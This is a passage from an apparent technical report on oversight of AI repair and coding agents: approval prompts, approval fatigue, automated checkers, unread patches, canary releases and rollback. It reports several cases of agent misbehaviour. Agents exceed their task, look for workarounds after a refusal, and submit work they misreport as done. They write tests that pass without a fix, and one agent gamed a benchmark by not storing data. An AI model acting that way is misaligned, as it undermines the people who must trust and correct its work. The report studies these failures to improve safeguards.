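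Under this formula, a configuration rollback has an *r* of 0.90, so it always scores at least 0.9 and runs without approval, however much damage the rehearsal predicts. A restart has an *r* of 0.10. If it is the only proposal, *B* equals *B*max, so a person must approve it even if the predicted damage is tiny. A team could avoid both problems by adding an absolute limit on blast radius.

Lowering the threshold to 0.3, which lets more actions through, raised recovery to 94%. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that removing the gate, which lets all actions through, reduced recovery by 14 to 20 points. Cai and colleagues acknowledge the more basic weakness that GuardedAct may execute an action that looks safe in the copy but targets the wrong service.

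### How carefully people check

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of the coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them, which suggests that they think harder about a plan than about one command among dozens.

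A controlled study gives stronger evidence of approval fatigue, the tendency to stop paying attention after many requests. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for coding work and replace one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

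At a catch rate of 13.6%, requiring approval for the traffic shift in the earlier example would prevent an expected loss of only $1,360, less than half the cost of the wait. An on-call engineer may catch more, because the testers were not working on their own systems and a repair agent asks for approval less often than a coding agent. The decline in the catch rate over a session is still a good reason to keep requests rare.

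*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) found that participants often approved actions that went beyond the agent's task, even when a permission prompt showed them the action. They approved 40% of such actions in the ordinary human-approval condition, 46% with an automatic mode, and 67% when they had written their own permission rules. The rules also affected which actions reached a prompt, so the higher rate doesn't prove that writing them made people careless.

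Some people stop reviewing agents' actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review played a part in 105 of 290 reports of problems with agents' handling of files. In 80 of the 105, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, the approval prompt gave the user too little information, often because it showed a command but not its effect on the files.

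Operations teams also worry that reviewers may approve agents' output without checking it. Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, raised this concern after letting agents respond first to low-risk requests in its operations work in 2025. By autumn 2026, its staff no longer intervened in individual tasks.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) concludes that if approval is a formality, the agent works at a higher level of autonomy than the company's policy states. An agent at Google's L2, for example, would in effect be at L3 without having passed the tests for L3.

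Automatic checkers are an alternative to human approval, but they also make mistakes. An earlier version of Anthropic's checker missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far. Often it detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved, for example because the user had approved something similar before. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves. Its figures give strong reason not to require approval for every small command, but little reason to drop it for a few important actions.

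### A request an engineer can judge

Azure's sample request for approval states that an application is slow because it uses too much memory, proposes a restart and warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime. An engineer can understand it quickly but has no way to tell from it whether memory is really the cause. A fuller request, for an invented incident, might contain the following:

| Part | Example |
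|---|---|
| Exact action | Move 20% of checkout traffic from cell A to cell B |
| Predicted effect | The dry run shows cell B rising from 55% to 68% of its capacity, with no lost requests |
| Evidence | Errors in cell A began two minutes after a deployment; cell B runs the old version and has none; the database check did not finish |
| Expiry | The approval lapses after 10 minutes, or earlier if cell B's load passes 60% |

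The system has to execute exactly what the engineer approved. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research showing that the executed action can differ from the approved one. Podala Narasimha proposes tying each approval to a hash, a short code computed from the tool and its settings, so that changing either one invalidates the approval.

A command's predicted effect matters because a harmless-looking command can hide a destructive one. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that first runs a command in an isolated copy and reports what changed. In one test, a command to update a database also dropped three tables. Claude Code's automatic mode allowed it. The report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, so the system's automated approver blocked the command. The median report was 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 for the full record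 of the command's activity, so a person could plausibly read one during an outage.

The evidence should include what the agent failed to establish. In the Azure shutdown, a request listing three completed checks and two missing ones would have given an approver an obvious reason to refuse. The evidence may also need to include the agent's earlier steps. Copying a database to temporary storage and opening that storage to the public may each be harmless alone, but together they leak the data. An approver who sees only the second step has no reason to object.

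An approval request needs an expiry time because cell B may no longer have room for the traffic if the engineer answers half an hour later. A refusal needs to last longer than an approval, since agents often look for another way to reach the goal. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests and then could not tell whether the agent's next approach respected those refusals.

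A team can measure whether its approvers read these requests. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends planting wrong but harmless proposals, which the system blocks if someone approves them. It also suggests tracking how long approvers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. The planted proposals give a direct but rough estimate of *q* in the formula. If approvers catch 12 out of 20, the 95% interval runs from about 36% to 81%. Even 36% would justify the wait in the traffic-shift example.

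## Checking and releasing a code patch that no person has read

A patch is harder to approve than a traffic shift, because nobody can know what new code does without reading it or running it. Some teams have stopped reading patches. Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, reported one person's guess that 30% to 40% of pull requests in the ecosystem around the code editor Cursor now merge without human review.

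A careful reviewer checks whether a patch fixes the actual cause and behaves correctly in cases the tests leave out, and whether it changes anything it shouldn't. If nobody reads the patch, the team has to check these things by running it, first against tests and then on a small share of real traffic.

### From the failure to the full release

Suppose an online shop's checkout crashes for some customers and an agent has to repair it.

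1. The agent reproduces the failure. It feeds the data from a failed order into an isolated copy of the checkout until the copy crashes in the same way. If it can't do this, it should hand over to an engineer, because it has no way to tell whether a patch works.
2. It writes a test that repeats the failed order and states the correct result. This test has to fail on the old code.
3. It patches the code, and the new test has to pass.
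4. A program runs all the older tests, to find out whether the patch has broken something else.
5. A separately run agent reviews the patch. It starts without the first agent's conversation, so it is less likely to take over a mistaken idea about the cause.
6. The team releases the patch to a few users. This is a canary release, in which a small share of traffic goes to the new version first.
7. A program compares those users with users who are still on the old version during the same period.
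8. If the comparison looks good, the release widens in stages, with a new comparison at each one. If it looks bad, the release stops and the old version returns.

The tests that accompany an agent's fix often pass even without the fix, so they give no evidence that it works. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined coding agents' fixes that were meant to make slow software faster. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests accompanying merged fixes also passed on the unfixed code. Of 30 merged fixes, nine brought no significant improvement or made the software slower. A pipeline can catch a useless test automatically by running it on the old code and rejecting it if it passes.

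A project's existing tests can't make up for the lack of a new one. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) divided 6,724 successful patches into separate edits and checked which were necessary. If the researchers had relied only on the projects' existing tests, they would have discarded 2,540 necessary edits.

A program should also run the tests itself instead of accepting the agent's report. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes one model that submitted work in every trial but, according to an outside check, solved the task in only 44% of them.

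### How a wrong patch passes every test

In this invented example, the checkout crashes when a customer has no discount because the old code tries to multiply by `None`, which is how Python represents the missing value.

```python
# Old code
def total(price, discount):
    return price - price * discount / 100

# Patched code
def total(price, discount):
    if discount is None:
        return 0
    return price - price * discount / 100

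# Tests
def test_normal_discount():
    assert total(50, 10) == 45

def test_missing_discount():
    total(50, None)   # passes if nothing crashes
```

The second test fails on the old code, as it should, and both tests pass on the patched code. The crashes stop and the alert clears, but every customer without a discount now gets their order for free. The test should have been `assert total(50, None) == 50`.

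Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, use the term "requirement gap" for a difference between what people want and what they have stated. In one example, nobody had written down that a customer without a discount pays the full price, because it is obvious. They also describe a model gap, where the test conditions differ from the real world.

In one example, an agent had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it later. The agent's version was six times as fast and passed every correctness test, but it didn't store the values. The benchmark produced its test values by a predictable method, so the new version generated them again when it had to return them. Real customers' values are not predictable, and the developers had never stated that a store must keep whatever a customer puts in it. Even a mathematical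 proof would not have caught the problem, since it could only have shown that the code met the stated requirements under the assumed conditions.

Replaying real traffic can expose some of these mistakes. The shop could run yesterday's orders through the patched code without charging anyone. The old code produced no totals for the orders that crashed, so there is nothing to compare the new totals with. But if somebody thought to have a program compare each total with the list price, it would find a lot of zeros.

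### Separate agents for diagnosis, tests and review

An agent that misdiagnoses a failure can also patch something that was never broken. The software-testing company mabl uses one agent to review records of sessions in which another agent did poorly. The reviewing agent was right about what had failed nearly 100% of the time, but right about the cause only about 75% to 80% of the time. mabl says it observed this across thousands of sessions, but doesn't explain how it established the true causes.

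The reviewing agent sees only the session record, not the code. mabl therefore treats its explanation as unconfirmed, and a second agent, which can read the code, tries to disprove it before anyone writes a patch. In one case the reviewing agent reported that the server was failing to delete a step. The second agent found that the deletion had worked, but another part of the program had put the step back four messages later. A coding agent given the first report would probably have made the program retry the deletion, which would have left the real fault in place.

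Papapanagiotou and colleagues argue for further separation, writing that at Google the agent that writes the code must be strictly isolated from the agent that defines the tests or reviews the result. If an agent treats a missing discount as a free order, it may write a test that expects zero, and its patch will pass. A separate agent working from the shop's pricing rules is more likely to write a test that expects 50. The white paper doesn't measure how many more mistakes this separation catches.

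Krentsel and colleagues explain why review by a second agent may catch fewer faulty patches than a team hopes. If every agent works from the same incomplete description of the software, extra reviewers scrutinize the patch more but add no new evidence about what users want. In the checkout example, a second agent that saw only the crash report and the patch might well approve it. Using separate agents to write and review a patch is more useful if they also have different evidence, as they do at mabl.

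Google's engineers also want people to approve the intended behaviour before an agent writes the code. For a small repair, the description of that behaviour could be a single sentence, such as "customers without a discount pay the full price". An engineer can check it in seconds, and it would have prevented the free orders if the test-writing agent had used it.

Automated review needs a limit as well. mabl's reviewers once criticized one patch for nine rounds, and by the end they were requesting changes to handle a very unlikely case. mabl now stops after three rounds on the same theme and records any remaining issues.

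### Three pipelines, three endings

| Pipeline | What starts a repair | Checks before the last step | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| SapFix, 2018 | A crash found by automated testing before release | The code compiles, the crash is gone, and tests find no new crashes | An engineer approves the patch |
| LaunchDarkly, September 2026 | An alert from monitoring or from a failed release | A second agent checks the evidence and the repair plan | An open pull request, with the on-call engineer asked to review it |
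| Chipp | A production error, slow responses, a chat message or an email | Tests, a check in a web browser, and an agent's review | The patch goes to production |

Facebook used SapFix to fix crashes, which suit automatic checking because a program can easily detect them. But the checkout patch above would have passed all three of SapFix's checks. Facebook relied on the engineer to notice when a patch stopped the crash by doing the wrong thing.

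LaunchDarkly sells feature flags and other software for controlling releases. Its *Stories from the Factory Floor* describes three agents that pass work to each other through tickets. A triage agent investigates an alert and writes a repair plan if it has at least medium confidence that the incident is real. A validator agent checks the plan against the original alert and can rewrite the plan or send it to a person. A third agent writes the code only after this check. Checking the plan first is sensible because a wrong diagnosis is easier to correct before there is a patch.

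Chipp's pipeline has no human reviewer. Chipp's founder, Hodnett, says in *Building a Self-Healing Bug Bot* that the company ships 20 to 30 production changes a day without pull requests. The article promotes a product based on the system. In one case, an error appeared in the logs at 3:31 a.m. and the fix was in production at 3:47. The agent that writes the patch also opens the affected page in a browser, clicks through it and reads any error messages, which can catch mistakes that the tests miss.

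A separate agent then checks the patch for security problems and unusual cases. It may edit the patch itself, and Hodnett describes no further review of those edits. Hodnett's published script also pushes the code whether the reviewing agent approves it or asks for more work. Hodnett calls this script simplified, so Chipp's version may be stricter, but if a team copied the published one, its review couldn't stop a patch from being pushed.

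According to Hodnett, the system succeeds on the first try 70% to 80% of the time, and the rest need a new prompt. The article doesn't report how many of the failures reached customers, and it doesn't describe a canary release. Chipp records whether each change causes new problems within 24 hours, but Hodnett gives no totals. Production errors start a new repair only when there are more than five in five minutes, so the free orders, which cause no errors, would go unnoticed unless somebody reported them.

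### Whether maintainers would accept the patches

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 patches by AI agents. The agents wrote the patches for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems that uses tests to decide whether a patch is correct. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

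That figure is already adjusted for the strictness of the maintainers, who accepted only 68% of the human patches that their projects had merged. Some of their objections were to style, which matters for maintenance but doesn't cause outages. The more serious objections were that a patch broke other code or didn't solve the problem. The newest model METR tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the agents had no chance to respond to criticism.

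Newer models still have trouble with this kind of work. On the benchmark in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. A patch that violates any essential requirement gets zero, and the others get a weighted score based on the criteria they meet, so these percentages are not the share of patches that maintainers would merge.

One group of criteria covers whether an agent that is told about a bug in one part of the code notices the same bug in a similar part. This matters a lot for repair agents because production alerts usually point only to the place where the failure first happened.

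Cognition sells a coding agent, and its tasks are probably larger than most emergency patches. Human patches might not get full marks either. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and Cognition's checks often found unusual cases that the original change missed.

Agents also tend to change more than they need to. In the 6,724 patches mentioned earlier, *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* found 2,717 unnecessary edits. After the researchers removed all of them at once, 99.8% of the patches still passed a strengthened set of tests. When nobody reads a patch, each of those edits changes live code for no benefit. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026), a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents, found that larger changes introduced more quality problems, and that size explained most of the difference between agents. A limit on patch size is therefore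 a simple safeguard.

### What happens after the merge

Studies disagree about whether agents' changes cause more problems later than human changes do. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by agents and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human changes in the same projects. When they were merged, the changes that later needed fixing looked almost the same as the others.

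Two other studies found the opposite. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that agents' pull requests were slightly less likely than human ones to introduce bugs. According to *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), developers reverted 1.1% of the changes made with Claude Code, 32% below the rate for human changes. When a person fixed a bug in a file, an agent was also less likely than expected to have made the previous change to that file.

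That last measure counts only fixes made by people. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, the same agent made 69.6% of the fixes to its earlier work, so counting human fixes alone could make agents look better than they are. The lower revert rate doesn't have this problem, but it may be lower because agents get easier tasks. All three studies cover changes that somebody decided to merge, usually in open-source projects, so they can't show how unread patches perform in a company's live systems.

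Surveys cover production directly, but they are weaker evidence. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports on a survey of 300 engineering leaders at large American and British companies. 81% said their organisation had had a production incident linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. They also estimated that 35% of AI-written code reached production before their teams fully understood it. Undo, which sells debugging tools, commissioned the survey. Large companies have many incidents, and the 81% figure doesn't show whether AI-written changes fail more often than human-written ones.

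### Sending only the risky patches to people

A team that can't read every patch can use a program to choose which ones people should read. Meta built a system called Diff Risk Score, which estimates how likely a code change is to cause a severe incident. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) tested several versions on past changes. The version in use at the time was a statistical formula based on facts such as the number of files changed, the author's experience with that code and earlier incidents involving the same files. The best new version was a language model trained on Meta's past changes, which also took the code itself as input.

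| Share of changes held back | Incident-causing changes caught by the formula | Caught by the best language model |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 18.7% | About 26% |
| Riskiest 10% | 27.9% | About 42% |
| Riskiest 50% | 84.6% | About 89% |

This is much better than holding back 10% of all changes at random, which would catch 10% of the bad ones. But at that setting, even the best version would let through 58% of the changes that cause incidents. The score helps a team decide where to spend its reviewers' time, but the other checks still have to catch most of the mistakes.

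Meta first used the scores to relax code freezes. Meta (2025) says engineers released more than 10,000 changes during one sensitive period in 2024, when a freeze would previously have blocked them, with little effect on production. Kurup, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, apply risk scores to releases at Amazon's Prime Video. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) examines how to explain a score, which would give reviewers an idea of where to look.

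By 2026 Meta was also using the score to skip human review. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe RADAR, which had reviewed over 535,000 changes and released over 331,000. An AI-written change generally has to pass three checks:

- Fixed rules exclude sensitive code, such as code that falls under financial-reporting law.
- The risk score has to be low enough. For most AI sources, only the safest 20% of changes qualify, while some types of task with a good record get a limit of 50%.
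- A language model reads the change, and has to be at least 8 out of 10 confident that it is safe.

For Meta's own code-editing agent, each type of task also needs 60 days without an incident. An approved change then waits for a set time, during which a person can still reject it.

Engineers reverted RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and the RADAR-reviewed changes caused incidents one-fiftieth as often. But RADAR chooses changes that already look safe, such as the removal of unused code, and these would have caused few incidents under human review too. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish cause and effect. Meta could get a clearer answer by sending a random sample of RADAR-approved changes to human reviewers and comparing the results.

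RADAR's figures are weak evidence about repair patches. A repair usually changes how the program behaves, often in a file just involved in an incident, and both make a change look riskier. A system like RADAR would probably send many such patches to a person. That seems right, as long as there are few enough for the person to read properly.

### What a canary release can detect

Before real users get a patch, a team can send it copies of live requests and discard its responses. Krentsel and colleagues recommend this step, called shadow deployment, between replaying old traffic and the canary release. In a checkout, the team must ensure that a copied request doesn't charge the customer again.

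Suppose the shop handles 100 requests a second and sends 5% of them to the patched version, the canary. The canary then gets five requests a second, or 6,000 in 20 minutes. Normally 0.1% of requests fail, so the team expects about 6 errors. If the patch raises the error rate to 0.5%, the canary would produce about 30, far more than chance would plausibly explain.

Smaller changes are harder to detect. The table shows how often the canary would set off an alarm at 15 errors, assuming errors occur independently.

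| Effect of the patch | Expected errors in 6,000 requests | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0.1% |
| Error rate doubles to 0.2% | 12 | 23% |
| Error rate rises to 0.5% | 30 | 99.9% |
| New fault in one request in 100,000 | 6.06 | 0.2% |

The alarm misses a doubling of the error rate about three times in four. Sending ten times as many requests to the canary would solve that, because the team would be comparing about 60 errors with 120.

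Rare faults are a bigger problem. The chance that a fault affecting one request in 100,000 doesn't occur at all in 6,000 requests is

(1 − 1/100,000)^6,000 ≈ 0.94

So in about 94% of such canary releases, the fault never occurs. Once all traffic goes to the patched version, it occurs about 86 times a day. For a 95% chance of it occurring at least once during the canary, the canary needs about 300,000 requests, which takes nearly 17 hours. By then there would be about 300 ordinary errors, and the three or so caused by the fault would not stand out in the total, so the comparison has to look for kinds of error that the old version never produced.

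The canary also has to measure more than errors. In the checkout example, the patch removes the crashes, so the error rate falls and the release looks successful, but the mistake would show in the average amount customers pay. Other faults appear only on certain dates, and a 20-minute canary can't test a billing program that runs once a month.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect the usual waiting times to become a bottleneck as AI produces more changes. They want staged releases that adapt to the evidence, with automatic checks sensitive enough to assess a system's health at machine speed. They also want the checks to cover programs that produce data, so that a mistake doesn't spread to the systems that use the data. Google has published no results for this approach.

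Automation can remove a release's wait for someone to look at a graph, but it can't make customers arrive faster. A service with 100,000 requests a second would send 300,000 of them to a 5% canary in one minute, while the shop needs 17 hours to send that many. If the shop released 25 patches a day and tested them one at a time, each would get less than an hour, and about 84% of the tests would miss a fault that affects one request in 100,000. Testing several patches on the same users would give each one more time, but any of them could then be the cause of a rise in errors.

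The shop can usually avoid this choice when a repair is urgent. If a mitigation has already stopped the harm, the shop can keep the patch limited to 5% of users overnight.

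## Undoing a change that fails

When a canary release looks bad, the team stops it and restores the old version. This undoes the change completely only if the new version had no lasting effects. The faulty checkout patch that gave away free orders also wrote wrong prices into the order records, and goods may have left the warehouse. Redeploying the old code prevents more free orders but doesn't correct those records or recover any shipped goods.

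### Code, configuration, flags and data

| What the team reverses | What it recovers | Usual time | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, by redeploying an old version | The program's earlier behaviour | Minutes | All later changes to the same program |
| Configuration, by restoring old settings | Earlier limits, traffic routes and so on | Seconds to minutes, or longer if programs must restart | Later changes to the same settings |
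| A feature flag, by switching it off | The behaviour without the flagged code | Seconds | The new feature, including any part that worked |
| Data, by restoring a backup | The records as they stood at the time of the backup | Minutes to a day or more | Everything written since then |

These times are rough, and few companies publish measurements. *Rollback is agent-driven*, by the consultancy VirtusLab, estimates that a rollback takes 10 to 15 minutes when people notice the problem and act on it, and two to three minutes when an agent does both. It gives no data for either figure, and much of the difference could come from noticing the problem sooner. The time needed to restore data varies most. Railway recovered PocketOS's database in 30 minutes once the two companies were in contact, while DataTalks.Club waited about a day.

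Switching off a flag is fast because the old and new code are both already on the servers. But it works only if a developer put the change behind a flag and the old code still runs correctly.

Code and configuration often depend on each other, so reversing one can break the other. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas (2026), in *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages*, write that returning to an older version of a program is generally safe, but not while the service is receiving new configuration. The older version may not support the new settings. Google's tools carry labels such as "safe", "reversible" and "destructive", but a separate policy check takes current conditions into account, because a fixed label can't show whether a rollback is safe at the time.

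Data can also make old code unusable. Zof AI's *Rollback-First Remediation*, a vendor's guide, lists returning to an old version among the easiest changes to reverse, but it puts writing orders in a new format in a worse category, where reversal loses something. The same release can fall into either category, depending on when the team reverses it. The team can redeploy the old version in the first minute, but an hour later there may be thousands of orders that the old version can't read, and somebody has to convert them before redeploying it.

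Restoring from a backup loses the most data. If a shop backs up its database at 2 a.m. and an agent deletes it at 5 p.m., the backup lacks 15 hours of orders. Some databases also keep a log of every change, so engineers can restore the backup and then replay the changes made before the deletion. This recovers nearly everything, provided the log was stored where the agent could not delete it.

Restoring a backup is a poor way to fix a few wrong records, because it discards correct ones too. The shop with the free orders would do better to find the affected orders and correct them individually.

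### What nobody can take back

A company no longer controls a payment once it has been sent. It can ask for the money back or send a refund, but a refund is a second payment and doesn't help a customer whose rent payment bounced in the meantime. Leaked data is worse, because a team can replace a leaked password but can't make strangers delete a list of patients. Writes made after the last backup are also lost unless another copy exists, as one did at PocketOS.

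For actions like payments, engineers use compensating actions, which leave the original action in place and counteract it. An online order might reserve an item, charge a card and then book a courier. If the booking fails, the program works backwards, refunding the card and then releasing the item. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a proposed design for systems run by agents, uses this method, which dates from 1987. The design also has the system test each plan in an isolated copy first, including a check that money and stock still add up after the compensation. Such a test could catch a program that refunds a customer twice because it ran the compensation again after a timeout.

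Delayed deletion, such as Railway's 48-hour wait, helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time and the agent lacks permission to erase the data early. It doesn't protect data that an agent overwrites. It also frees no space during the waiting period, so an agent can't immediately fix a full disk by deleting data.

### How Stratus undoes its own repairs

Stratus, the research agent that did well on repairs in SREGym, builds a way to undo changes into every repair. It treats a group of commands as a transaction, so it either keeps all of their changes or reverses all of them (Chen, Pan and colleagues, *STRATUS*, NeurIPS 2025).

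Stratus needs a number for how badly the system is doing. It adds up three counts, each multiplied by a weight:

severity = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × broken service targets + *w*₃ × unhealthy machines

If the whole system is down, the severity is infinite. A repair then goes like this:

1. Stratus locks out its other agents, so that only one of them can change the system.
2. It records the current state and severity.
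3. It runs the commands of its repair plan, at most 20 of them. Before each change, it saves the old state of the affected object on a stack.
4. It measures the severity again. If the number is no higher than before, Stratus keeps the changes.
5. If the number is higher, a separate undo agent goes through the stack from the latest change to the earliest and restores each object.
6. Stratus checks whether the alert has cleared, users' requests succeed and all components are healthy. If not, it makes a new plan and tries again, up to nine times.

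In one of the paper's examples, the severity is 15 when Stratus installs a faulty version of a program. It rises to 24 and then 30, so Stratus undoes the changes and the severity returns to 15. In another example, moving work off a machine temporarily raises the severity from 12 to 18, but the severity ends at 9 and Stratus keeps the result.

The guarantee follows from steps 4 and 5. Each attempt ends with a severity no higher than the one it started with, so no series of attempts can end above the original severity. Chen and colleagues call this Transactional No-Regression. It rests on three assumptions:

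- Only one agent changes the system at a time.
- An undo restores the earlier state exactly.
- No transaction exceeds a fixed number of commands.

Stratus enforces these as far as it can. Its diagnosis agents can only read, and it either refuses commands it cannot undo or replaces them with safer ones. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. The limit of 20 commands is a compromise. Stratus with GPT-4o solved no problems when the researchers allowed only three steps per problem, and about 54% when they allowed ten. Allowing more than 15 steps helped little.

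The guarantee covers only the state between attempts, not what happens during one. In the first example, real customers would have been using the system while the severity doubled from 15 to 30. To protect them, a team has to limit how long an attempt lasts and how many users it can affect, as well as check how it ends.

### How much the undo helps

Chen and colleagues tested Stratus with and without its undo feature on the repair problems in two benchmarks. All versions used GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

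| Version of Stratus | AIOpsLab problems solved | ITBench problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Undo and retry | 9 of 13 | 9 of 18 |
| Retry without undo | 3 of 13 | 9 of 18 |
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 2 of 18 |

On AIOpsLab, retrying barely helped unless Stratus first undid the failed attempt's changes. Retrying took an average of 812 seconds per problem with the undo and 1,222 without it. On ITBench, the undo made no difference to the number of problems solved. Stratus fixed eight of those problems by restarting the failing programs, so there was rarely any damage to reverse. An undo therefore seems most useful when failed attempts leave lasting changes, though 13 problems are too few to say how large the benefit is.

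Clark and colleagues also credit undo-and-retry for Stratus's mitigation rate on SREGym, the highest of any agent they tested. But they didn't run Stratus without it, and several of them had helped build Stratus. Claude Code, using the same model without undo-and-retry, did almost as well, and it did much better than Stratus once the researchers added brief, unrelated disturbances.

Stratus often ran out of time in those noisier runs. After a wrong diagnosis, it made 1.6 attempts on average, down from 3.8 without the disturbances. Noise could also make Stratus reverse a good repair, because the severity goes up if an unrelated program crashes while the repair is running. Clark and colleagues didn't measure how often that happened.

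### When somebody else changes the system

The assumption that only one agent makes changes is usually false in production. Stratus can lock out its own agents, but its lock doesn't stop an engineer, a deployment program or another company's agent from making changes.

For example, suppose an agent raises a service's limit from 100 requests per second to 200. Three minutes later, an engineer sees that the database is overloaded and lowers the limit to 50. The agent then finds that the system is worse than before and restores its saved value of 100. This erases the engineer's change and doubles the load on the database.

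Google's action gateway checks for other actions in progress before it lets an agent act, but an undo needs a similar check of its own. Before restoring a setting, the agent can compare the current value with the one it last wrote. If they differ, somebody else has changed the setting and the agent should hand over to a person. This comparison doesn't catch every conflict, because an engineer might have left the setting alone but added a second database that relies on the new value.

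Exact undo is also difficult in production. Stratus can restore a program's description in Kubernetes, but it can't recover unsaved work the program held in memory or recall a message it sent to another company. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such cases need more elaborate compensating actions. Stratus would also have kept the patch that gave away free orders, because the patch reduced the number of errors and the severity score counts only alerts, broken targets and unhealthy machines.

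Both benchmarks use test systems, so they don't show how often these conflicts would arise in practice. This limitation is common in the field. In *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems*, Balasubramanian (2026) classified studies of the reliability and scalability of cloud and related systems. Only 15.8% of those with a clear setting used production data or a production deployment.

### Six later changes

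A rollback also removes every change released after the faulty one, so it discards more work the longer the fault goes unnoticed. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call this the Intervening Pull Request Problem.

They give no figures, but the shop with 25 releases a day can serve as an example. If the releases are spread evenly over the day and each contains one change, then

later changes = 25 × hours until discovery / 24

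If a shop makes 25 evenly spread releases a day, about six more changes will have gone out by the time a fault is discovered six hours after its release. If the shop releases only during an eight-hour working day, the number is nearly 19. At 100 evenly spread releases a day, a fourfold increase like the one Google plans for, it is 25.

Most of those changes can wait a day. If one change in 20 is essential, such as a security fix, the chance that at least one is essential is 26% among six changes and 72% among 25. Finding faults sooner helps as much as releasing less often. If the shop found this fault after an hour, there would usually be only one later change to lose.

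The shop can also revert just the faulty change and keep the others. This produces a combination of code that has never run in production, and it may not work if a later change builds on the faulty one. Reverting a single change is easier when changes are small. InfoQ's *Rootly Drops Small PR Rule as Agentic AI Changes Code Review Economics* (2026) reports that Rootly, which makes incident management software, has stopped requiring small changes now that agents write most of its code. Rootly looks at blast radius instead and prioritizes flags and the ability to roll back. That could work well if each risky part of a large change has its own flag. Otherwise, reverting one mistake also removes the rest of the change.

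### Rollback or a new patch

Google's engineers would rather switch off a flag or have an agent write a small patch than roll back, but they have published no results for such patches.

A rollback restores a version that has already served real users, and it doesn't require a correct diagnosis. The agent only has to find the release after which the trouble began, which is often much easier than explaining what caused it. A new patch depends on that explanation, and METR's reviewers would have rejected about half of the agents' patches that passed the tests.

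The risks of a rollback are also easier to check beforehand than those of a new patch, which may contain mistakes nobody knows about. A program can list the six changes the rollback would remove, and an engineer can look through them for a security fix in a minute or two.

A patch is the better choice when the old version can't read the new data or has a security hole that attackers are already using. It can also be better when the harm is small and many changes have been made since. But a patch takes time. In a simulated outage that Carlesso and Medrano Llamas describe, Google's Gemini found a faulty configuration change in less than two minutes. An engineer still had to review the correction and wait for the release.

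That correction restored the old configuration and added a safeguard against the same mistake. In an emergency, it would be safer to release the two separately, because the old configuration has already run in production, while the safeguard is new and could have a fault of its own.

A reasonable order is to switch off the flag if there is one, then consider a rollback and check what it would remove. If it would remove something essential, the team can try to revert only the faulty change. A new patch comes last, unless one of the exceptions above applies. It should still go through its tests and a canary release.

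### The reversal that made things worse at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, a faulty release at the American trading firm Knight Capital led to losses of more than $460 million from about 45 minutes of trading. No AI was involved, but one of the attempts to undo the release made the damage worse. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission settlement order in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

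Knight had a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. It ran on eight servers. In late July, Knight installed new code and reused an old flag to activate it. The same flag had once activated Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A technician forgot to install the new code on one server, and nobody checked.

Power Peg had also been broken since 2005, when Knight moved the code that stopped it once an order was complete. So on 1 August, seven servers handled flagged orders properly, while the eighth continuously sent new orders to the market. Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders.

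While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Orders kept arriving with the flag set, so those servers began running Power Peg too. The SEC found that this worsened the problem but didn't say how much of the loss it caused.

Staff had reversed the code but left the flag on. Turning the flag off would have been much safer, because orders without it would not have activated Power Peg. The old code had never run with that flag set since Power Peg broke, though its years of use made returning to it seem safe.

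Before the market opened, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the event. It ordered Knight to pay a $12 million penalty and hire an independent consultant to review its controls.

A repair agent could make the same mistake if its designers assume that a rollback is always safe. Stratus's guarantee depends on the undo working. In production, an agent should measure the system's health after a rollback, as it does after any other change.

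### A rollback drill

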